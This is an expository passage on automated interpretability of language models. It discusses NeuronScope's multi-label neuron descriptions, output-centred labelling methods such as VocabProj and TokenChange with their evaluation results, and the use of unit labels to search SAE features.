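A polysemantic unit may score badly because one short label can't describe it. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives each neuron several labels instead. GPT-4o first writes broad descriptions of the neuron's top examples, which come from web text and chatbot conversations. It then splits these descriptions into single conditions, such as "This neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'". Software groups conditions with similar meanings and keeps one from each group. GPT-4o rewrites each remaining condition up to five times, guided by how well each version predicts the neuron's activations.

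Liu and colleagues tested this on frequently active neurons in three language models. They found an average of about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and between two and three in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Rewriting raised the average correlation by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer they tried. In one Gemma layer, it rose from 0.517 to 0.619.

These gains are relative to the same method without the rewriting, so they don't show that splitting beats a good single label. Each round also tries eight versions and keeps the best. If the reported score comes from the same texts used to choose the best version, some of the improvement comes from picking versions that scored well by chance.

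A bigger concern is that NeuronScope groups descriptions rather than the examples themselves, so it may count different wordings as different meanings. One Llama neuron has three labels: the token "Rolla", towns known for particular institutions, and towns anywhere in the world. Rolla is a university town in Missouri, so these look like one idea at three levels of generality. The single label from Choi and colleagues' older method seems more useful. It describes American towns, such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, often with a university or state nearby in the text.

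To show that the meanings are separate, a researcher could sort the neuron's examples among the labels and test each label on new texts that fit none of the others. For this neuron, texts about large cities without a famous university would be a good first test.

### Labels for what a unit makes the model say

All these labels describe what activates a unit, but a unit may be easier to understand from its effect. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might make the model capitalize the next word, or it might help count sentences, and a list of full stops would not show which.

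Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, propose two ways to label the effect. VocabProj uses the network's weights. If $v$ is the direction that a unit adds to the network's activations and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final activations into a score for each token, it calculates

$$w = W_U \, \text{LayerNorm}(v),$$

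where LayerNorm is the network's usual rescaling before that step. The largest entries of $w$ belong to the tokens the unit promotes, and the smallest to those it suppresses. TokenChange instead fixes the unit at a high value on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, GPT-4o mini turns the list of tokens into a label.

One feature's top examples involve companies competing and bidding, but it promotes the word "war". Together, these suggest that the feature helps the model complete phrases like "bidding war". A label based on only the examples or only the promoted word would mislead someone who wanted to use the feature to change what the model writes.

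Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether each label described what activates the unit and how the unit affects the model's output. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the unit according to the label and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the first five had a higher average activation. In the output test, the researchers strengthened the unit while the model wrote, and did the same with two random units. Gemini then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would succeed 33% of the time.

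| Source of the label | Gemma-2 SAE features: input / output | Llama-3.1 SAE features: input / output | Llama-3.1 neurons: input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 56.6% / 49.2% | 30.3% / 71.8% | 85.6% / 36.9% |
| VocabProj | 50.1% / 56.5% | 18.2% / 64.2% | 71.2% / 45.8% |
| TokenChange | 44.7% / 54.9% | 21.4% / 72.0% | 74.0% / 43.8% |
| All three sources together | 66.6% / 64.9% | 36.0% / 71.2% | 86.2% / 41.8% |

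(The SAE features here come from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.)

Labels from top examples were better at predicting what activates a unit, and output-centred labels were usually better at predicting its effect on the output. The exception was Llama's SAE features, where top examples beat VocabProj on the output test. For Llama's neurons, labels from top examples did well on the input test but barely beat guessing on the output test. But the input test is lenient. The label "ships in port" would probably pass for the dock unit, because a few of the sentences that match it would happen to contain "dock".

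Among 100 Gemma features whose two labels both passed the tests, the researchers judged 41% of the pairs similar. In 23%, the output label was a more general version of the other, and in another 23% the two described different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13% had no clear relation.

Output-centred labels also need no corpus, so they can describe features that have no top examples. The researchers took 1,850 Gemma features that Neuronpedia listed as dead and tried about 1,600 prompts on each, built from the output labels and the promoted or suppressed tokens. They activated 62% of the features in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in another part of the network. Most of the successful prompts contained just the start-of-text marker and one token. We would need to test the same number of random prompts to know how much the labels contributed. But the result shows that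 many "dead" features do activate, on text that the corpus didn't contain.

These methods depend on the vocabulary, so they work poorly for units whose effect is hard to express in words, such as one that tracks position in a sentence. VocabProj also works less well in early layers, whose output many later layers still process.

### Using labels to search

A label with a precision of 0.64 is a poor basis for a claim about what a unit represents, but it can still be very useful for finding units to study. Suppose an SAE has a million features, 100 of which respond to medical dosages. A search of the labels returns 150 features, 60 of them correct. Someone can read the examples for all 150 in a day or two and discard the other 90. Without labels, that person would have to read the examples for about 10,000 randomly chosen features to find one that responds to dosages.

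The 40 features that the search missed are the main problem, because nothing draws attention to them. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the network has no such feature. Searching output-centred labels as well would find some of the missed features. Running a few dozen texts about dosages through the network and listing the features that activate on them would also find some, without relying on labels.

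Filtering units by score speeds up a search but can remove the most interesting ones. OpenAI found that most of its well-explained neurons were "not very interesting", and that GPT-4 explained many interesting ones poorly. A low score may mean that the unit has no simple meaning, or that the labelling model failed to find it. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, argue that scoring written labels makes these two cases hard to tell apart, and propose measuring how interpretable features are without writing labels first.

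Labelling models can also improve their draft labels by testing them. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 suggest possible counterexamples, measured the neuron's activation on them, and had GPT-4 revise the label, which raised the labels' scores. For the neuron that activates only on "2000", a single sentence containing "2001" would be enough to correct the label.
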